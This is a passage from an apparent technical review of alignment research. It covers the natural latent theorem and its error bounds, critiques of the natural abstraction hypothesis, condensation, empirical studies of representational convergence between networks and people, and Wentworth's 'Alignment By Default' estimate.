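Suppose Λ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, so that $\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$. Given any value of Λ, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too, but they are also always equal.

Let $p$ be the probability, given that value of Λ, that $f_1(X_1)$ equals some particular $v$. The probability that both functions equal $v$ is $p$, because they never differ, and also $p^2$, because they are independent. So $p=p^2$, and $p$ must be 0 or 1. Once Λ is known, Λ′ has only one possible value, so Λ′ is a function of Λ. This version of the proof assumes that Λ and Λ′ take finitely many values. Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for any number of observables.

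Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates. Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observables as Alice, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ always agree in his model too. By the argument above, his latent determines their common value, which is Alice's latent.

The converse also holds. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediator Bob might use. One of these is $X_1$ itself, because someone who knows $X_1$ learns nothing about $X_2$ by hearing $X_1$ again. Her latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so it must be a function of $X_2$ too, and that makes it redundant. Among latents that mediate, then, Alice can guarantee

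$$\Lambda^A=t(\Lambda^B)\ \text{for some function } t$$

if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is natural. She does have to start with a mediator. Otherwise a "latent" that never varies would qualify, since it is a function of everything.

It follows that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that this gives many systems a reason to use it. A system that can pass only a little information from its observations to its predictions does best to pass on the smallest mediator, and a system that may lose individual inputs does best to rely on what is redundant.

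### Two thousand coin flips

In real cases the conditions hold only approximately. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information, in bits, that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still give about each other once Λ is known. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_i$ is the entropy $H(\Lambda'\mid X_i)$, the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing $X_i$. For two observables,

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

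Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who thinks a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

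A rough estimate gives a similar figure, about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and within it the first median has nearly one bit of uncertainty.

The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits if we use the larger redundancy error twice. If we count the two errors separately, the bound falls to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

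Carol's median is still not a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the median accounts for only 0.9 of them. In this example, a mediator determines a nearly redundant variable, but the two variables are different.

The guaranteed error grows as the number of observables rises above two, so it helps to group them, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500.

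### What the guarantee means for a goal

Suppose Alice is a person whose goal is given by a score $U(\Lambda^A)$ on a natural latent $\Lambda^A$, and Bob is an AI whose variables $\Lambda^B$ mediate between the same observables. Then Bob can express Alice's goal as $U(t(\Lambda^B))$. If his goals can be any function of his variables, his hypothesis class includes her goal. For concepts of this kind, that solves the part of the pointers problem in which the AI's model lacks the variables a person's values depend on.

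Bob can be a network rather than an idealized reasoner with labelled variables. If the network reads $X_1$ and predicts $X_2$ from some internal state, that state is a mediator in the network's own model, since $X_1$ adds nothing to the prediction once the state is known.

But a translation can exist without the AI having the concept in any useful sense. If Bob's latent is just $X_1$, a raw recording, the theorem implies only that someone could compute Alice's concept from the recording, which was already part of the redundancy assumption. The guarantee is more informative when Bob's variables discard most of what he observes, because it then shows that he has not discarded her concept.

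The translation may also be long. If Alice and Bob number the same million possibilities in unrelated orders, the function $t$ could need a table with a million entries. The translation may also be impractical to compute. Suppose both observables contain a number N, the product of two primes that are each a thousand digits long, and are otherwise unrelated. Bob's latent is N, and Alice's is the pair of primes. Both are natural latents, and each determines the other. Computing Bob's latent from Alice's takes one multiplication, but computing hers from his requires factoring N, which no known method for ordinary computers can do in a reasonable time.

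A small error bound does not rule out rare disasters, because it limits only the average error over the situations the agents expect. A translation could fail completely in one situation in a million and add almost nothing to that average. Goals that fit the same training often lead to different behavior in such unusual situations.

The theorem also doesn't determine which goal Bob has. His variables may contain much more information than Alice's concept, and other functions of those variables could fit the training equally well.

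It is also unclear how many of the things people care about are natural latents. For the diamond in the vault, the observables could be videos from two cameras. If a thief could have hacked both, neither video is enough to tell whether the diamond is there, so its presence is not redundant over the videos. If the observables are instead two halves of the stone, the crystal structure of either half shows that the stone is diamond, but Alice and Bob then have to agree about the inside of a stone that nobody examines.

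The redness of a marker may be a natural latent over parts of the marker, and the redness of a car over parts of the car, but a general concept of redness also requires that these be the same redness. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* is motivated by the question of what makes them the same, and proves a theorem meant to help answer it, but does not connect the theorem to the question. A goal such as "be honest" raises the same question, because it has to pick out one property across many kinds of conversation.

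### If the learners predict different things

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. People and a more capable AI would disagree wherever the AI predicts better, and those are often the cases where people most need its answers.

Approximate agreement between two learners' predictions does not guarantee that they share a concept. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. By the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions differ by about 50 bits.

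Alice's natural latent is the whole message. Bob's is a constant, because the tiny chance he gives the channel of working adds less than a billionth of a bit of shared information on average. Each latent is extremely accurate for the agent that uses it, yet the two differ by a million bits. Longer messages can make this gap arbitrarily large.

One answer is that 50 bits is a lot of evidence, so people whose beliefs about a channel differ that much should have different concepts of it. Another is to choose the latents more carefully, since either agent can build one that gives the other's view a small probability. The two latents still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the observables differs by only about 100 bits. The post extends this to other distributions, with a bound that gets worse as the number of variables grows.

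### If they divide the world differently

Alice and Bob also have to agree on what counts as $X_1$ and $X_2$. Suppose a picture has four pixels, where the two on the left always match, the two on the right always match, and the left and right colours are independent. If Alice splits the picture into rows, the two rows are identical, so her natural latent is the whole pattern. If Bob splits it into columns, the two columns are independent, so his natural latent is a constant. Both predict the picture perfectly, and their latents differ only because they split it differently.

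The theorem gives no rule for how to divide the observables. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them as separated in space or time. That is often an obvious choice for physical objects, but it is less obvious how to divide the observables for a friendship or a promise.

### When no natural latent exists

Even with full agreement, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the observables are independent given their shared value. A little noise can violate this condition, as in *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), where $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy that noise sometimes replaces with a new flip.

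| Chance of replacement | Bits that both observers can extract with certainty | Information shared on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 bits |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 bits |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 bits |

With any noise, every combination of values is possible, so the only functions guaranteed to match are constants. This example still has an approximate natural latent. With 1% noise, $X_1$ itself mediates exactly, and $X_2$ determines $X_1$ to within 0.045 bits.

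Continuous quantities are harder, because two observers rarely arrive at exactly the same number. A looser definition allows a latent to contain noise and requires only that the second observable add little information about the latent once the first is known. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) asked whether a noisy natural latent can always be replaced by a deterministic one that is nearly as good. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) offered a proof, but one step was invalid. A new proof followed in August 2026.

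The looser definition has its own limits. Write $I$ for the information that variables give about one another. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives an identity that holds for any latent and any two observables:

$$I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The left side adds up what each observer is missing about the concept. The right side is the information the concept carries beyond what the observables share, plus any shared information it fails to explain. If a concept explains everything the observables share, both observers can fully know it only if it carries no more than that shared information. Both observers also fully know a constant, but a constant explains none of what the observables share.

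The bias of a coin or die explains everything that two long runs of equal length share, but each observer lacks about half a bit of information about it. Seeing the other's run would give her that half bit, however long the runs are, because it would double her data and halve the variance of her estimate. The same limit appears for two measurements that follow a joint bell curve. As they become nearly identical, the best concept that explains all their agreement still leaves each observer half a bit short. If the concept may leave some of the agreement unexplained, the best compromise has an error of about a fifth of a bit.

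Half a bit of information matters little when two observers share a lot, but when they share little, explaining all the information they share can leave each of them missing more than that amount. So two learners with overlapping but imperfect views can have nearly the same rich concept of something they both observe well, but no worthwhile shared concept of something they both observe poorly.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

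The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a broader claim than these theorems, since it predicts which concepts learners will use. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when systems use the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first might form the concept "blue". The post suggests that, for any concept, one could find a similar pair of systems where only one forms it.

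Goals may have a similar effect. In another thought experiment, two agents recolour a six-by-six grid of pixels. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for a white rim around a black centre. If both have to use short programs, the first would probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". An agent with unlimited memory might form none of these concepts, because it could store a separate action for each pixel.

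Wentworth replied that systems don't need similar sensors, but that those with very different sensors must be more capable before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves but have concepts of both. He accepted a stricter test for goals, agreeing that it would count against the hypothesis if highly capable systems with different goals failed to converge. He expects convergence only among systems whose goals reward general-purpose ability. Such systems could do without natural abstractions only by using enormous amounts of computation or data. Narrower systems would each use some of the natural abstractions.

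The theorem does not cover the two cameras, because one system predicts colours and the other doesn't. The grid isn't a clear counterexample either. If the starting colours are random and independent, the grid's parts share no information, so "top half" is not a natural latent over them. The concept comes from the scoring rule. Another commenter pointed out that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do. By the same reasoning, an AI that has to predict people has a use for concepts that matter only because of human purposes.

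A related objection is that even temperature depends on a choice of *coarse-graining*, which means grouping detailed states and ignoring the differences within each group. The motion of the molecules does not determine how to group the states or how large a chunk of gas to consider. In a simple gas, a temperature estimate based on the energy of one molecule is typically off by about 80%, while one based on a million molecules is off by less than 0.1%. Temperature is therefore a natural concept for large chunks of gas but not for single molecules.

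The usual reply is that observers have less choice than this suggests. Real instruments make small errors, which chaos soon magnifies, so only a few quantities, such as energy and volume, still help to predict the gas a short time later. Chunks of very different sizes also lead to the same concept. This reply is good for a gas at equilibrium but weaker for people or institutions, whose parts differ from one another and whose details can matter for years.

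### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers many concepts at once instead of a single latent. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from a known list by consulting notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions together, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

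Compressing everything into one notebook saves space overall, but the clerk has to fetch all of it for any question. Separate notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics would both have to explain differential equations, so the clerk would fetch that explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids the duplication. In the theory, the answers are given variables and the notebooks are latent variables.

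*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) sets out the conditions for a perfect arrangement, in which no set of questions requires more text than its answers contain. One condition, which resembles redundancy, is that each latent must be recoverable from any single given variable it helps to explain. Another is that the latents must form a hierarchy, with those that explain more variables above those that explain fewer. Points scattered around several centres, which are themselves grouped around more distant centres, come close to meeting these conditions. One latent gives the centre of a cluster, and a latent above it gives the centre of a group of clusters.

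If two learners have perfect arrangements of the same given variables, each latent of one is a function of the matching latent of the other and the latents above that one. The result that two natural latents determine each other is the special case where one latent is at the top and the remaining details of each observable are below it. But condensation requires both learners to organize their variables well, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem requires only one of them to have a natural latent.

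Condensation also depends on which variables are given. Demski prefers to treat them as questions that someone wants answered, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Two learners with different questions can therefore end up with different concepts, even if each has organized its own variables perfectly.

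## Whether networks and people form the same concepts

The natural latent theorem gives conditions under which two learners must share a concept, but it doesn't establish how often real learners do. Researchers have measured this by comparing networks with each other and with people. The comparison with people matters more for intended goals, because networks could all share concepts that people don't use.

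### Counting shared neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we sense. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns something researchers can measure, namely which inputs a network encodes as similar.

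Comparing two codes number by number would be pointless, since one network might describe a picture with 400 numbers and another with 4,000. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each of $n$ inputs, they find the $k$ other inputs with the most similar codes in each network, and count how many are on both lists:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ is the list of neighbours of input $i$ in network A. The score is 1 if all the lists match and 0 if they have nothing in common.

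Suppose three networks each encode four pictures, using two numbers per picture. The first number depends on the kind of object and the second on its colour.

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow coin | (2, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Blue coin | (2, −1) | (10, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Yellow gem | (−2, 1) | (−10, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Blue gem | (−2, −1) | (−10, −1) | (−1, −2) |

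Let $k$ be 1. In network A, the yellow coin's nearest neighbour is the blue coin, at a distance of 2, while the yellow gem is at a distance of 4. In network B, the yellow coin's nearest neighbour is still the blue coin, although the yellow gem is 20 away. Each of the other three pictures also has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so A and B score 1 with each other. In network C, the yellow coin's nearest neighbour is the yellow gem, and C scores 0 with A.

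Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks in this way, with $k = 10$ and 1,000 photographs. Networks that did well on more of 19 standard tasks had codes that were more alike. The researchers then compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. Language models that predicted text better had codes more like those of the vision networks.

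The similarity score between vision and language reached only 0.16, so about 1.6 of every ten neighbours matched. Two unrelated representations would match on about 0.1 of every ten, so the similarity is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### Why codes might converge

One argument in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Each new task rules out some representations, much as each new training example can rule out some of the objectives that fit the earlier ones. The argument doesn't apply to systems built for one narrow purpose, which can rely on shortcuts. In one of the paper's comparisons, the representations of networks trained on both pictures and text became less similar to those of language models after further training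 just to classify images.

Another argument is mathematical, and it covers *contrastive* learners, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Under some assumptions, the best code $f$ for this purpose satisfies

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. If they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 1.39. Now suppose one network sees pictures and another reads descriptions, and every event has exactly one picture and one description of its own. The probabilities are then the same for both networks, and so are all the distances between codes. The two codes can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

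Real pictures and descriptions don't match so exactly. Huh and colleagues note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that two networks cannot converge fully if they receive different information. Consistent with this, they found that more detailed captions made language models' codes more like those of vision networks. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) add that training sets may differ in their statistics, and that it is unclear how the argument applies to language models that learn in other ways.

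A smaller test on colours supports the general idea. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models encode their names. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar people find the colours.

Convergence may also occur because researchers often try to build systems that perform like people, and most use similar hardware. Existing networks may therefore be more alike than possible networks in general.

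### Correcting for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can look more similar that are unrelated to what they learned. First, many measures compare the whole pattern of similarities between inputs, and these measures give positive scores even for random codes when the codes are long relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

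Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, and repeat the entire analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. Let $t$ be the score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed. A real score $s$ then becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\,0\right)$$

For example, a score of 0.50 looks impressive, but if shuffled captions often give 0.40, the corrected score is only 0.17.

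Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. The correlation between the language model's ability and linear centred kernel alignment, the best-known measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure of overall similarity, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

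Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart inputs are. The mathematical argument implies a stronger result, that all the distances match. They also caution that there is no true scale of similarity to check their scores against, so the weak results don't support convergence but don't rule it out.

### Neighbours and distances

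Unlike neighbour overlap, the measures that lost their trend cover the whole set of inputs instead of small neighbourhoods, and they depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. The measure links all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, once for each network, and counts the links that both trees contain.

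Among the same 204 pairs, those with more shared neighbours also had more shared links (rank correlation 0.968), and similarity again increased with ability. Convergence therefore extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

You and colleagues then asked how closely the distances agree. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter.

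| $\tau$ | Difference in length that halves the weight | Similarity left, neighbours | Similarity left, links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 2 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | About 7% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | About 0.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row counts less against convergence than it appears to, because few codes from separate training runs would agree on distances to within 1%. The trend is better evidence. The advantage of more capable networks shrank as the test became stricter, so greater ability seems to bring networks closer on which things are related, but much less on how strongly they are related. The same pattern appeared in comparisons of video networks with language models.

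### Attributes as the shared part

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation of why neighbours would match while distances do not. In their account, a network's code for an input $x$ is a sum over the attributes that $x$ has:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in Z(x)} m_i(x)\,a_i+\eta(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the set of attributes of input $x$, such as "round" or "metal". The vector $a_i$ is the direction that stands for attribute $i$ in this network, $m_i(x)$ is the attribute's strength, and $\eta(x)$ is error. Only $Z(x)$ is the same for every network. If the error is small and the directions are nearly perpendicular, inputs that share many attributes are close together in every network, but the exact distances depend on each network's strengths. In the example with coins and gems, networks A and B have the same attributes with different strengths.

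To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of codes for captioned photographs. Neighbours usually matched better with the sparse features than with the original codes, especially between vision and language networks. The few exceptions were mostly pairs of networks that handle the same kind of input. Subtracting each network's average code, which removes one simple difference between networks, also increased the overlap for every pair.

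Networks' encodings of common English words overlapped most for the most frequent words. The overlap declined as words became rarer, at about the rate one would expect if the error in an encoding shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. This is a reason for concern about goals, because the situations in which two candidate goals favor different actions are often rare in the training data. The networks had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models.

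The account also complicates the correction for network size. Bangachev and colleagues found that wider networks keep the directions for different attributes closer to perpendicular, which would make their codes genuinely more similar. Some of the similarity counted as an effect of width in the shuffling test might therefore be real.

### Networks that predict what happens next

A network that models a changing world might need particular concepts to predict it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested this in five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and moving a rope. They took several already trained vision networks, kept them fixed, and trained a predictor on top of each to forecast that network's next encoding. They compared the predictors' internal representations with those of one reference predictor, chosen because it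 planned well.

Most predictors built on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, became more like the reference during training. The predictor built on ResNet, an older convolutional network, remained very different from it. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture. But the ResNet predictor was also much worse at planning in several tasks, with a success rate of 0.26 in one where the reference reached 0.90, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of ability.

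The predictors' similarity didn't come only from the vision networks beneath them. Early in training, the predictors were mostly less alike than those networks, and then they often became more alike again. With longer training, their similarity sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. The table gives the share of tasks that the combined predictor completed. The predictors are built on the vision networks DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE.

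| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall with a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Every combination worked fairly well in the maze, but in the other task the combinations that started with MAE failed almost completely. The MAE predictor was weaker there even on its own, and an adapter cannot restore information that the first half has lost. Two networks' codes can therefore be good substitutes for each other for one purpose and useless for another, and a single similarity score would not show this difference.

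### People and networks choose the odd one out

Researchers can't read the codes people use, so they mostly rely on people's judgements to compare them with networks. In the *odd-one-out* task, a person looks at three objects and picks the one least like the others. The choice shows which two objects the person considers most similar, and millions of such choices reveal which properties people use to judge similarity.

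Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human choices about which object in a group was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. They also computed 20 million such choices from the codes of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. They then summarized each set of choices with a small number of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that together predict the choices. This took 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

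The similarities between objects, measured in people and in the network, had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions, one from people and one from the network, correlated at up to 0.80, and others much less. People relied mostly on what objects are or what they are for. The network relied much more on how objects look, as did four other networks. This reliance on appearance was weaker in CLIP, which learns from pictures together with text.

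Even well-matched dimensions differed in what they covered. People and the network both had a dimension for animals, but some animals scored high for people and very low for the network, while cages and wire mesh scored high for the network. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so training a learner only to classify photographs may do little to make it separate the two. People and the network also often made the same choice for different reasons, so making the same choices doesn't establish that they have the same concepts.

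Newer models' concepts seem closer to people's. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from language models, some of which could also process images. They summarized the choices with 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped objects much as people do. The dimensions also matched activity patterns in human brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. According to Xinhua (2025), the models that could process images made choices more like people's than the others did. Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical.

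Which of a model's concepts differ from ours depends partly on what it has experienced. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on properties such as emotion but poorly on what a thing feels like or how people move when they use it. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 came closer to human ratings than GPT-3.5 and linked the gain to GPT-4's training on images, which seemed to help even with touch. A goal like "don't hurt anyone" depends partly on such bodily concepts.

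Mahner and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which training networks to match human similarity judgements made them more reliable on unfamiliar data. So the gap between networks' concepts and people's can be narrowed, though this requires human judgements about the relevant objects.

### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers also compare networks with people by recording people's brain activity while they read or listen, giving a language model the same text, and testing how well a weighted sum of the model's internal activity predicts the recording. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies, 22 of which use this method, and concludes that larger and more capable models tend to predict brain activity better, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests.

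The evidence they review is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. One study found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same size. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem with size. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, about as much language as a child hears, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. If that is right, most of what makes current models more capable adds little to this kind of similarity.

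### What a shared response stands for

Two networks, or a network and a person, may have internal states that respond to exactly the same pictures in every test but still stand for different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects claims about convergence to an old question in the philosophy of mind. If a state in someone's brain responds to dogs, and also to a horse in bad light, why does it represent "dog" and not "dog, or horse in bad light"? The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. A record of what triggers the state can't answer the question, because it includes both the dogs and the horse.

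The coin detector in the CoinRun network responded to coins and once to a curved yellow-brown shape. It may represent coins, in which case its response to the shape was a mistake, or it may represent "coin or curved yellow-brown shape", in which case all these responses were correct. Test pictures without such a shape cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because both predict the same responses. Even if a second network's detector picked out the coins perfectly in those pictures, the same uncertainty would apply to it.

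Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does for the system. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that this function comes from evolution. Networks didn't evolve, but on Nicholas Shea's more recent theory, a system can also acquire functions through learning. This happens when using a state in a certain way repeatedly leads to success. A response that doesn't fit the function then counts as an error.

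For CoinRun, an account of meaning based on training removes one ambiguity and leaves another. The detector helped the network because coins earned reward, while curved background shapes did not, so "coin" is a better description than "coin or curved shape". But every coin in training was also next to the end wall. The detector's history of success is therefore the same whether its function was to find coins or to find the end of the level, and an account based on that history cannot distinguish the two.

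How the rest of the network responds to the state provides further evidence. Researchers could activate the detector in a place with no coin and watch whether the agent goes there or keeps moving right. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying the mechanisms inside networks as well as the similarity of their codes.

### How much interpretability can recover

Tools for looking inside networks are useful but incomplete, and can make a network look more human than it is. Mahner and colleagues checked what the network's dimensions meant with three common methods: highlighting the parts of a picture that mattered, generating pictures that scored as high as possible, and changing one property of a picture at a time. All three largely supported the labels people had given the dimensions. Only the direct comparison with human choices revealed the cages and the mesh.

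As Bangachev and colleagues acknowledge, one feature in a sparse autoencoder may respond to several unrelated things or take over part of another feature's role. Autoencoders trained with different seeds also learn different features, so two of them could lead to different descriptions of the same goal.

Anyone describing a network's features also has to use human words. If a researcher labels a state "coin", the disjunction problem still applies, because the state may also cover things nobody would call a coin.

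### What a similarity score implies about goals

A high score doesn't guarantee that a network can express the intended goal. The network must also give different codes to situations that differ in value, and a single exception can matter. Suppose two networks encode 1,000 pictures identically, except that the second gives a picture of a fake diamond the same code as a picture of a real one. With ten neighbours per picture, this typically changes the fake diamond's own list of neighbours and one entry in each of about twenty other lists, so the score is still about 0.997. But no goal defined over the second network's code can distinguish the fake diamond from the real one.

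A low score doesn't show that the goal is missing either. Networks A and C in the first example have no nearest neighbours in common, yet both record the kind of object and its colour. Either network can express any goal that the other can express as a weighted sum of its two numbers. Testing the relevant concept directly, using cases that people find hard to tell apart, is a better way to find out whether a network can express a goal.

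Similarity scores are more informative about which of the available goals training selects. Suppose each of the three networks learns a weighted sum from one example, the yellow coin, which should score 1, as the learner did in the earlier example with size and brightness.

| Network | Learned weights | Score of a blue coin | Score of a yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
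| B | (0.099, 0.0099) | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| C | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The same goals were open to all three networks. A and B, which have matching neighbours, both learned to prefer a blue coin to a yellow gem, while C learned the opposite. But A and B can still act differently. If scores add up and each network must choose between three blue coins and two yellow ones, A gives the blue coins a total score of 1.8 and the yellow ones 2, so it takes the yellow coins. B gives the blue coins 2.94 and takes those.

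## Whether shared concepts would narrow the set to the intended goal

Even if a network has the concept its designers care about, training still has to make that concept its goal. John Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that this could happen without special effort, if developers kept training larger networks with whatever methods worked well. He thought it unlikely, but possible enough to take seriously.

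Wentworth imagines training in two stages. A network first learns to predict a large amount of unlabelled data. It then learns from examples or ratings of what people want, starting with the features it already has. For this to produce the intended goal, four things have to be true:

- The network that learned to predict has a simple internal form of what people value.
- The later feedback is consistent with what people value.
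- The learner uses its internal form of people's values, because this is an easy way to do well on the feedback.
- No other concept within its reach fits the feedback as well.

Wentworth thought the first of these had about a 70% chance of being true, and that if it was, the rest had a 10 to 20% chance. Together these give 7 to 14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term. His long-term estimate was perhaps half that, because the aligned system would then have to help develop better methods for aligning its successors, and nobody could be sure that it was aligned itself.

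He also argued that success by this route would be unusually complete. A system that fits a reward to people's behaviour learns at best an approximation of what they value, and the errors could grow as the system designs its successors. If it instead adopted a whole concept it already had, it would start with a basically correct version of what people value, so a natural target should make a near miss less likely.

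### From predicting people to knowing what they value

A system can predict people well without having a usable concept of their values. Wentworth's example is a model that simulates every molecule in a group of humans. It can predict anything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but only in the way the people themselves do. Similarly, a molecular model of a forest contains trees but has no variable for "tree".

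Real networks often have such a variable, in the form of a single unit or one direction in the internal activity that responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this happens because a network can't pass every detail from one part of its calculation to another, so it passes on the information that is relevant far away. The exact positions of a tree's molecules affect almost nothing far away, because random motion in the air between the tree and an observer masks their effects. The concept "tree" summarizes the information that remains. The natural latent theorem later formalized a version of this idea.

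Wentworth then extends the idea from trees to values, a step that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes. A network that predicts people needs a concept of a human. Wentworth expects values to be part of the information in that concept, much as a branching pattern is part of the concept of a tree. His largest doubt was whether properties of natural concepts work this way.

Some evidence suggests that language models represent particular values simply. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied a stage of training in which an open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the answers and compared these differences with its internal representations of various values. Before any training, this comparison predicted how the model's values would change, with a rank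 correlation of 0.741. But these are the values the model expresses, and a direction in its internal activity for one such value captures much less than a concept of everything people care about. Safety-related values also rose when the model learned from examples and fell when it learned from preferences, so one stage of training can undo part of what another achieved.

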